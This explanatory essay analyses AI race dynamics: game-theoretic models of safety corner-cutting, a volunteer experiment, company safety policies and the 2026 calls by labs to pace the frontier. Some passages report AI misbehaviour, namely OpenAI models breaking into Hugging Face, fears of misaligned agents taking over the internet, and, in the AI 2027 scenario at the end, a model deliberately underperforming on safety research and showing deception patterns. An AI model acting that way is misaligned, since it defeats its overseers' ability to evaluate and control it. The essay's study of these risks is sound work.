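Adding teams can lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, µ is 4 and e is 0.5, the chance of a disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely with five teams. If all teams knew every team's capability, going from two teams to five would raise the risk from 12% to 27%.

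### What a slow takeoff does to the prize

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be so powerful that arriving first brings a huge advantage. This fits a fast takeoff better than a slow one, in which a company that finishes four months behind the winner will have an AI nearly as good. It can use that AI to earn money, defend itself and develop the next one. Losing is less harmful to it, so e is lower. If e falls from 1 to 0.5, a leader with the same lead can maintain twice the level of safety.

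Enmity in these models includes how much losing the race would harm a state, as well as its hostility toward its rivals. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, expect states to cut few corners on safety in a race for the next fighter jet, even against a bitter rival, because losing would do them little harm.

The payoffs in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) give a rough estimate of how large the winner's advantage, W, must be before racing makes sense. A player gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely. Racing has a safety level of 0.85, while a pause is completely safe. If two equal players both pause, each can expect 1 − W/2. If a disaster is worth 0, a player that breaks the pause can expect at most 0.85, even if racing guarantees victory. Breaking the pause therefore cannot raise a player's expected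 payoff unless W is above 0.3.

A slow takeoff may also reduce Δ, the other number in the formula for the leader's safety. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so a lead of 1 is just enough to cover full precautions. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and precautions lengthen any takeoff by a quarter. In an 8-month takeoff, precautions take two months, so the lead covers them twice over (Δ = 2). In a 24-month takeoff, they take six months, and the lead covers only two thirds of them (Δ = 0.67). If e is 1, the leader then has a one-in-three chance of causing a disaster, compared with none in the faster takeoff. But if the slower takeoff also reduces e to 0.67 or less, the leader can still take full precautions.

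Some precautions take the same time however fast the takeoff is, like the six months of work on a control mechanism in Bostrom's example. A four-month lead covers the same share of that work in a fast or a slow takeoff, and the slow takeoff is safer because its prize is smaller. In this model, a slow takeoff weakens caution only if it reduces the share of precautions that the lead covers by more than it reduces the prize, and nobody has measured either effect.

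A gradual takeoff may not shrink the prize for coming first very much. Sytsma's simulations suggest that the first company may keep its customers and data centres long after rivals match its models. Beliefs about the speed of takeoff also matter more than its actual speed, because developers choose their precautions before they know how the takeoff will go. A company that expects a fast takeoff will behave as if second place were worthless, even if the takeoff turns out to be slow.

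Luck reduces the pressure too. In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this rule, for two states, with a probability:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead in score))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity, and m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 88% of the time if m is 10. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a great deal and a state gains little by cutting corners. In most of the cases studied, risk rises with decisiveness.

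Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races become more decisive as the remaining steps become clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could predict fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and it was spending heavily and working in secret. If AI follows the same pattern, developers will feel the most pressure late in the takeoff, when their systems are also the most dangerous.

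A slow takeoff can make a race less safe even if the prize is smaller, because several developers may run powerful systems at once and any of them could cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that states take fewer precautions in this situation than when only the winner uses the technology, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. If the states know nothing about capabilities and enmity is at its maximum, each takes half as many precautions when the winner and loser affect safety equally as when only the winner affects it, unless the maximum safety level limits the result.

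### When rivals can respond to each other

In these models, each developer chooses its precautions only once. Real companies can slow down, see what their rivals do, and speed up again. Whether this flexibility helps depends on whether one developer's restraint reduces the total danger.

According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), fear of a catastrophe does not slow a race. A catastrophe would ruin every player no matter who caused it, so the risk appears in all their payoffs and cancels out when they decide when to deploy. Even a much worse catastrophe would not deter them. This makes sense if a rival will go ahead regardless, because a developer that waits gives up the prize and still faces the danger.

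The result is different if the rival might slow down too. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and in institutions, rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, which is a chance per year of a disaster that would end all their profits. Pacing means keeping level with the threshold. The term echoes Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow AI development so that safety research can catch up.

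Each firm's profit depends on its own capability A and its rival's capability B:

profit = e^(αA − βB)

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, three outcomes are possible:

| Hazard | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | They race, and lasting joint pacing is impossible |
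| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing can sustain itself |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing can sustain itself, and constant racing cannot |

For example, suppose α is 0.4 and β is 0.2, so a year of racing raises a firm's own profit by 49% and cuts its rival's by 18%. Suppose also that safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. The firms then race if the hazard is below 10% a year, may either race or pace if it is between 10% and 20%, and can sustain pacing but not constant racing if it is above 20%.

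The lower limit is the extra profit growth that both firms get if they both race rather than pace. Below it, they would choose to race even if they could make a binding agreement. The upper limit is the growth that a firm loses by slowing down while its rival races. Above it, a firm would rather slow down for a while even if its rival did not. Between the limits, both firms prefer pacing, but neither wants to slow down alone. Each can support pacing by threatening to race if the other does, but if both expect a race, both will race.

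A "low" hazard in this model can still be very dangerous. At 8% a year, two firms racing for a decade have a 55% chance of causing a disaster. They accept this risk because they count only their own lost profits, and would be more careful if they also counted the harm to others. Faster safety research would also help. If safety advanced three quarters as fast as a racing firm, the limits would fall to 5% and 10%, and the firms could sustain pacing at a hazard of 8%.

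Removing the rival would not necessarily make a firm more careful. Under the same profit formula, a firm with no competitor would race at any hazard below 20%, because no rival's progress would reduce its gains. Two firms could pace at a hazard of 15%, where one firm alone would race. This result depends on the simple profit formula and assumes that the single firm cares only about profit, but the model does not support the idea that competition is the only reason developers take risks.

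Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see each other's models only after a fixed delay, when the models are deployed. A firm can race in secret during the delay and build a lead before its rival reacts. If safety advances half as fast as a racing firm, a six-month delay lets the firm build a lead worth three months of racing.

The delay the firms can tolerate depends on the hazard. With the same profit figures and a discount rate of 30% a year (the firms value next year's profits about 30% less than this year's), they can sustain pacing with a delay of up to six months if the hazard is 11% a year, and up to about three years if it is 15%. If the hazard is below 10%, they cannot sustain pacing with any delay. By comparison, Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that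 outside evaluators could shorten the delay by tracking the models companies use internally.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, had earlier modelled two firms that cannot restart after they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, but never earlier than a firm without a competitor would. The latest possible stopping point moves further into danger as the market rewards a lead more steeply. In one example, it is 1.0 on the model's scale of technology if the firms share the market equally whatever their quality, and 3.5 if a firm one unit ahead gets 73% of the market.

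If news of a stop travels too slowly, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. A firm will also keep racing if it thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. When trust is between these extremes, faster news can make things worse at first, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news is fast enough.

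### Where the pressure to race comes from

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts a larger share of those resources into speed, which raises the risk of disaster. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though the expected value of building AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that staying out would not protect a firm from a disaster someone else caused, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

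Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it can reduce the risk when there are fewer firms than this critical number and increase it when there are more. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only a few developers, because each would have less to spend on safety as well as on speed.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the reasons why companies race. The model asks how much the total risk must fall before a company accepts one more month of delay:

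required reduction = r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

The first term is discounting, because a month's delay postpones profits, and r is the monthly discount rate. The second term is the shared hazard. A company that slows down alone removes only 1/N of the risk that all N companies could remove together, so it needs a larger benefit to justify the delay. The third term is the contest, which depends on how much arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning the market (κ) and on the prize's share of the industry's total value (π).

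Gan's main example has three companies. Discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points a month, the shared hazard contributes 0.5 and the contest contributes 7.5. The companies spend half their computing power on research, complete their takeoff in 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximize their joint profits would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6%.

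If the contest disappeared but the companies still chose their speeds separately, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. If each company first had to count all the risk from its own research, that alone would lower the risk to 33%, and removing the contest would then account for only 39% of the reduction. The average of these two shares is 65%, but it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

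Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a published scenario and assumed that companies put half their computing power into research, so these numbers are not estimates from real companies. Gan then attributed to the contest whatever discounting and the shared hazard could not explain. If companies put that much into research because they think a catastrophe is unlikely, the model overstates the contest's importance.

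Gan's calculations also support the idea that a slow takeoff reduces the pressure to race. The next table shows the effect of changing only the length of the takeoff, while the rewards for arriving early stay the same. The lengths are for companies that spend half their computing power on research.

| Length of takeoff | Share of computing power spent on research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
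| 9 months | 95% | 77% |
| 18 months | 50% | 75% |
| 36 months | 33% | 66% |

Reducing the prize has a larger effect. In the 18-month case, cutting it from 50% to 25% of the industry's value lowers research to 8% of computing power and the risk to 49%.

A slow takeoff that makes each company more patient could still leave the world no safer if it also gives a fourth company time to catch up. In the 18-month case, the risk is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four.

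Requiring more safety work has a limited effect because companies respond by doing more research. If companies must each spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, they also raise the share for research from 50% to 75%, leaving less for customers, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. The common rule reduces the risk much more because it limits speed directly.

### Which results survive a change of assumptions

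The most consistent result is that a larger reward for being first means less caution. This holds in the models that let the reward vary, whether it is described as enmity, a winner's advantage, a share of the market or a commercial prize. Results for the other three factors are less consistent.

| Model | More rivals | Closer rivals | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Usually more risk | More risk if capabilities are public | Knowing no capabilities is safest |
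| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Two states only | More risk if capabilities are public | Public capabilities are safer than private ones, unless the race is very decisive |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms only | Pacing may be easier | Seeing hidden progress sooner helps pacing |
| Gan | More risk | Compares equal companies | Sharing all findings at once removes the extra pressure to race |

The effect of the number of competitors is fairly robust, although part of it depends on how each model counts risk. Gan's main example assumes that adding companies changes total risk only if companies change their speed. In another version, each company adds its own risk. The pressure on each company then peaks at three competitors, but total risk still rises with each company added, from one to five.

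Closeness is a less reliable sign of danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader lets its rival catch up before both settle at a safe speed, which is easier when its lead is small. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up. But in related work from 2021, as Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise it, a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. The risk may rise because a state facing defeat has little to lose by gambling if it considers defeat almost as bad as a disaster.

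The models also disagree about what happens if one developer slows down alone. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, fear of catastrophe gives no developer a reason to slow down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down too if the first company's commitment is believable. Gan's result falls between these. If one of three companies slows to the speed of the common rule, the other two cut research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is only about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it applied to all three.

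Information has the least consistent effect, partly because the models deal with different kinds of it. One kind is knowledge of who is ahead. This can calm a race if the laggard learns that it cannot win, or intensify it if the rivals learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that rush. The public launch of Sputnik revealed a close race and started a dangerous competition in space. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence that the model is correct.

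More information about whether a rival has stopped or is secretly racing usually helps, because restraint is worthwhile only if others can see it and respond. When nobody can verify a pause, each company is tempted to cheat and fears that its competitors are already cheating.

The last kind is the research itself. If every company published its findings on AI capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the speed of the common rule. But this would make misuse worse, since the findings would also help everyone else who wanted powerful AI. Gan notes that they would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. In practice, companies usually publish late and withhold their most valuable methods, so publication could spread dangerous capabilities widely while the leading companies still have secrets to race with.

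## Evidence that rivals give up caution

In the racing models, every developer works out its best strategy and follows it, but real people and companies may behave differently. The evidence about them comes from an experiment with volunteers and from what AI companies have promised and done, especially in 2026, when their leaders began to call for a slowdown.

### A race between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a racing game online in pairs. Each player took the role of a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points straight away:

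| Player's choice | If the rival chooses Safe | If the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round it had a 20% chance of ending, so the average length was nine rounds. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner, or a player who tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything:

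chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Even in the 90% version, a player could gain by occasionally choosing Unsafe. In a nine-round game, two players who always choose Safe finish with 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize at a 10% risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 points. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 7 points.

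On average, players chose Unsafe 58% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted more caution at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both versions. At a maximum risk of 10%, they chose it 64% of the time, but the researchers ran that version later and with a different mix of nationalities, so the lower risk may not explain the difference. The researchers also could not predict who would choose Unsafe from how willing people were to gamble in a separate lottery task.

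After these predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns and found that the best predictor was the rival's last move. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%.

Falling behind had a smaller and less certain effect. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. This result was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those in front were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. The evidence is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests.

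Everyone played against a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made people less careful. The game is also a poor model of competition between AI companies. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Players had no regulators, no reputation to protect and no way to talk to each other, and they could see every risk their rival took.

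The finding most likely to carry over is that people copy a rival's recklessness, because players in many other repeated-game experiments also copy each other's moves. Copying could also encourage caution, since players were more likely to choose Safe after the rival had done so.

### Safety policies with an exit

The largest AI developers publish policies on the safeguards they will have in place before they build or release more dangerous models. Some of these policies have let the developer relax its safeguards if a competitor is less careful. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

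Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar provision. If a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, since this would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

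These provisions depend on the argument that only added risk counts, and they share its weakness, because several companies could each lower their safeguards in response to the others. Close followers also make these provisions easier to invoke. When open-weight models with weak safeguards are only months behind the frontier, a developer can often point to a less careful competitor.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it could not ensure that its safeguards were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself while competitors pressed ahead. This is direct evidence for the fourth premise, because a company weakened a commitment and gave its rivals as the reason. The change does not show that Anthropic tested its next models less, and two months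 later the company kept Mythos Preview from the general public because of the model's hacking ability.

A developer that holds back a finished model loses sales but can still use the model for research. A developer that promises to stop training risks much more in a race, because it could lose its place at the frontier.

### Cheaper models

Competition could also weaken caution by leaving companies less money to spend on it. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI announced price cuts of 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Anthropic abandoned a plan to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5, which cost $10 per million output tokens, compared with $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. One Los Angeles entrepreneur told Liu that GLM-5.2 was as good as Claude for about 70% of daily work.

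After an 80% price cut, a company needs to sell five times as much to earn the same revenue. That could squeeze safety budgets, but there was little sign of a general squeeze that summer. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn (2026) cites in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* American models still earned more than Chinese ones. Liu found that eight of the ten most used models on the platform OpenRouter were Chinese, but Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 kinds of task.

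None of these figures measures what a company spends on safety, and money may not be the main constraint. The precautions that matter most in a race take time and computing power, and a company with fast-growing revenue can still be unwilling to fall two months behind. Low-priced competition would be more dangerous if it reached the most profitable models, because companies would then depend more on being first with the next model.

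### The calls to slow down

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published a report on AI systems that build their own successors. The company wrote that slowing down would probably be good, but only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions and could check on one another. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Anthropic added that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

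Employees of rival companies made the same argument together on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they warned that automated AI research might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but they asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" later.

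The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the start-up Thinking Machines. OpenAI also endorsed the statement as a company. Altman said the company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

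The comparison with a prisoner's dilemma may be too pessimistic. In that game, each player does better by defecting even if the other is certain to cooperate, so a company would race even if it knew that its rivals would slow down. The signatories claimed only that a company would lose too much by slowing down if its rivals did not. Their claim also fits the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which every firm would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same. In that case, reliable information about rivals may be enough to get companies to slow down, whereas a prisoner's dilemma would require penalties for racing.

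In early September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Around the same time, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said that America couldn't pause because "the Chinese won't pause".

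On September 12 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a plan. He gave two reasons for it. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. The plan had three steps:

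1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

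Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let the evaluators confirm it. He did not propose halting training, and he expected that progress would "still seem fast".

The heads of three rival companies supported him within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

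Amodei accepted that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they delayed longer. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, but China's lag has averaged seven months. Working at half speed instead of stopping would not help, because a seven-month lead would last 14 months but still delay the most dangerous systems by only seven. The limit may be somewhat looser, since Chinese developers who learn from American models would have less to copy. But the second step would probably not provide the time Amodei wants without the third, which depends on the talks between the United States and China.

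### Safety or protection from competition

An agreement among competitors to slow down closely resembles a cartel. Amodei wrote in an essay that some conversations between companies would need a narrow exemption from antitrust law, which forbids rivals to restrict competition. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

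Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies only on press reports and executives' public statements. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) notes that the plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding by itself to slow down. If the plaintiffs win, each company could lawfully slow down only on its own, which the companies say they cannot do.

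Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and suggest their own way to structure safety talks. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether existing law already allowed this kind of cooperation.

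David Sacks accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture before the essay. In August Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage, for example by exempting companies with low revenue or low spending on training. After the essay, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise people would know the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

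A slowdown that binds only the leaders should help their competitors by giving them more time to catch up. But it would protect the leaders if it came with tests or licences that newcomers could not afford, or if it limited how fast followers could improve. The leaders would also save money if they could all spend less on research without losing customers to one another. The suspicion is therefore reasonable, but it depends on terms that the companies had not yet agreed in September. A company can also have a commercial motive for a measure that makes AI safer.

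### Whether the companies are trapped

The companies' own statements are weaker evidence of a trap than they seem. A company that wants to keep going has an incentive to say it can't stop alone, because this shifts the blame to its rivals. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. But many of the July signatories were ordinary researchers, and Coxon gave up a job over the issue, so their views are harder to dismiss as an excuse.

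OpenAI has also shown that a leading company can pause on its own. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped parts of its training for two weeks. Kahn reports that in mid-August some of its largest training runs were still on hold while it added monitoring and made its test environments harder to escape. OpenAI nevertheless released GPT-6 Astra in early September, to great acclaim. Two weeks is a small part of the roughly two-month gap between the leading American companies, so the pause doesn't show that OpenAI could do the six months of safety work in Bostrom's example without falling behind. It also came after an accident, when continuing as before would have been hard to defend.

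The events of September are better evidence that a few close rivals can talk than that they can slow down. Four companies publicly agreed on a direction, and at least three had been working together. But in November, two months after Amodei's essay, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's index. The companies may still have kept their word, since Anthropic may have done much of the work on that model before September, and Amodei had said progress would still look fast. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone has slowed down, because they don't know how fast the companies would otherwise have gone.

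A better test of the fourth premise would check whether companies spent less time testing their models whenever rivals got closer. If they did so even as models became more dangerous, that would support the premise far more strongly than anything executives say.

### Competing to be safer

Competition can also push companies to take more care. Anthropic has long said that it wants a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safety as well as ability. For example, Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedded evaluators, and Altman promised them the same access at OpenAI within a day, according to the Chinese report *AI三大死敌罕见联手* (华尔街见闻, 2026). Players in the experiment also tended to respond cautiously when others showed caution.

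This precaution was relatively easy to copy. Evaluators take up staff time and may embarrass the company, but they don't stop it from training the next model. Anthropic evidently doubted that setting an example would be enough, because it also called on governments to require the same access at other frontier companies. The evaluators could still make more demanding precautions possible later, since companies will find it easier to slow down if someone they trust can confirm that their rivals have slowed down too.

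Customers reward some kinds of safety. A business will pay more for an AI agent that doesn't delete its files or leak its data, so developers have a reason to make their models reliable. But a customer gains little from a model that refuses to help other people build weapons, or from tests that no model can escape. The higher spending on American models doesn't show how much customers value caution, because those models are also more capable. Liu describes a video maker in Chengdu who kept returning to Claude, despite having accounts blocked, because it was better at complex coding.

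Rivals also have a reason to draw attention to each other's failures. Amodei used OpenAI's incident as one of his two main arguments for a slowdown, but he added that similar, less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic and urged every company to act as if OpenAI's had happened to it. A company that expects such publicity has more reason to prevent accidents, but it may also have more reason to hide them. OpenAI had already disclosed the break-in when Amodei wrote about it. A competitor would have had little chance of discovering a failure that never left OpenAI's own computers, whereas evaluators inside the company could have found it.

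## What a single leader could do with its lead

The fifth premise is that a single leader far ahead of everyone else would have time to spare. The argument starts from the fact that nobody can fully test a dangerous AI before somebody has built it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) places the crucial time between human-level and superintelligent AI, when AI first threatens human survival and work on safety and governance is especially valuable. Close rivals would force a developer to hurry through this period, but a leader without them could pause partway through.

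During the pause, the leader could test its model for months instead of weeks. It could move researchers and chips from the next model to safety work, and use the current model to help. It could also keep the weights on its own servers and give defenders access first. Anthropic did this on a small scale with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the model found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software in its first weeks of restricted use.

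In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that helps explain why the ability to stop matters so much. In this model, a developer is safe as long as its most capable AI stays within the developer's "safety range", the level of capability it knows how to handle. Safety research raises that level. Tests warn the developer when its AI is about to exceed it, but a warning is of little use if the developer would lose too much by stopping.

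With a large enough lead, a developer might also be able to stop others from building unsafe systems, for example by buying up chips, persuading its government to restrict competitors, or sabotaging their projects. This would protect the world from careless followers, which a pause alone cannot do, but a developer able to stop everyone else could also dominate them.

### How much of the lead is usable

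Suppose a developer needs six months of safety work at the dangerous stage and cannot begin it earlier. Its nearest rival follows the same path at the same speed. With a nine-month lead, the developer can finish the work and still be three months ahead. With a three-month lead, the rival catches up when the work is half done, and the developer must skip the rest or let the rival pass it. Anthropic accepts that one company could pause immediately, but expects this would mainly "change who the front-runner is".

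Even the developer with the larger lead can't count on all nine months. It may have misjudged the rival's position, the rival may steal some of its methods, and the rival may speed up when it sees a chance to get ahead. A rough formula is:

usable lead = (estimated lead − margin for error − months lost to theft) / rival's speed-up

Suppose the developer keeps two months as a margin for error, theft shortens its lead by one month, and the rival becomes 1.5 times as fast. Any one of these alone would leave the developer at least six months, which is enough, but together they leave only four. With the same deductions, the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones on average would shrink to less than three, and the two months between the leading American companies would disappear.

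Stolen weights are harder to allow for than stolen methods because they could wipe out the whole lead at once. If a rival has a 30% chance of stealing the weights at the start of the pause, the developer has a 70% chance of keeping its full nine-month lead and a 30% chance of keeping almost none of it. The 6.3-month average makes the lead sound sufficient despite the chance of losing nearly all of it.

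These deductions could also be too large. In Gan's model, a follower that learns from the leader slows down when the leader stops, because it has less left to copy.

### Knowing and guarding the lead

A leader will use its lead to improve safety only if it knows that it is ahead, keeps its work secure, believes the danger is real and is willing to stop. While the United States was building the atomic bomb, it went about two years without knowing that it was ahead. Germany had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. But the physicist Werner Heisenberg was working for the Nazis, and the Americans continued to fear a German bomb. In November 1944, they learned that they were ahead when Samuel Goudsmit's intelligence team examined captured documents in Strasbourg.

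An AI developer that is far ahead could make the same mistake and refuse to pause if it suspects its rivals of holding back stronger models.

The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, was not secure either. It employed Soviet spies, yet its security officers compiled a thick file accusing an innocent physicist, Joseph Rotblat, of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from his 1985 memoir, that the intelligence chief had to concede that the file was worthless. The Soviets still had to produce the material for a bomb, whereas someone who steals a model's weights needs only the computers to run it and people who know how to use it.

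AI companies are poorly protected against such theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put the companies at level two or three and doubt that any could reach level four or five within a few months. A leader would therefore need to improve its security long before it planned to pause.

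The scenario *AI 2027* illustrates how quickly a lead could shrink. In the story, China's best company is about six months behind the American leader, OpenBrain, in mid-2026. China then pools its researchers and chips and steals the weights of one of OpenBrain's models. By August 2027 the gap is two months, although OpenBrain has much more computing power.

### Believing the danger

In the same story, OpenBrain's researchers find signs in September 2027 that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. Agent-4 does better at some safety research when they add random noise to the model, as if it had been doing the work badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also keep detecting patterns associated with deception and AI takeover. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, but others reply that the evidence is circumstantial and that China is only two months behind.

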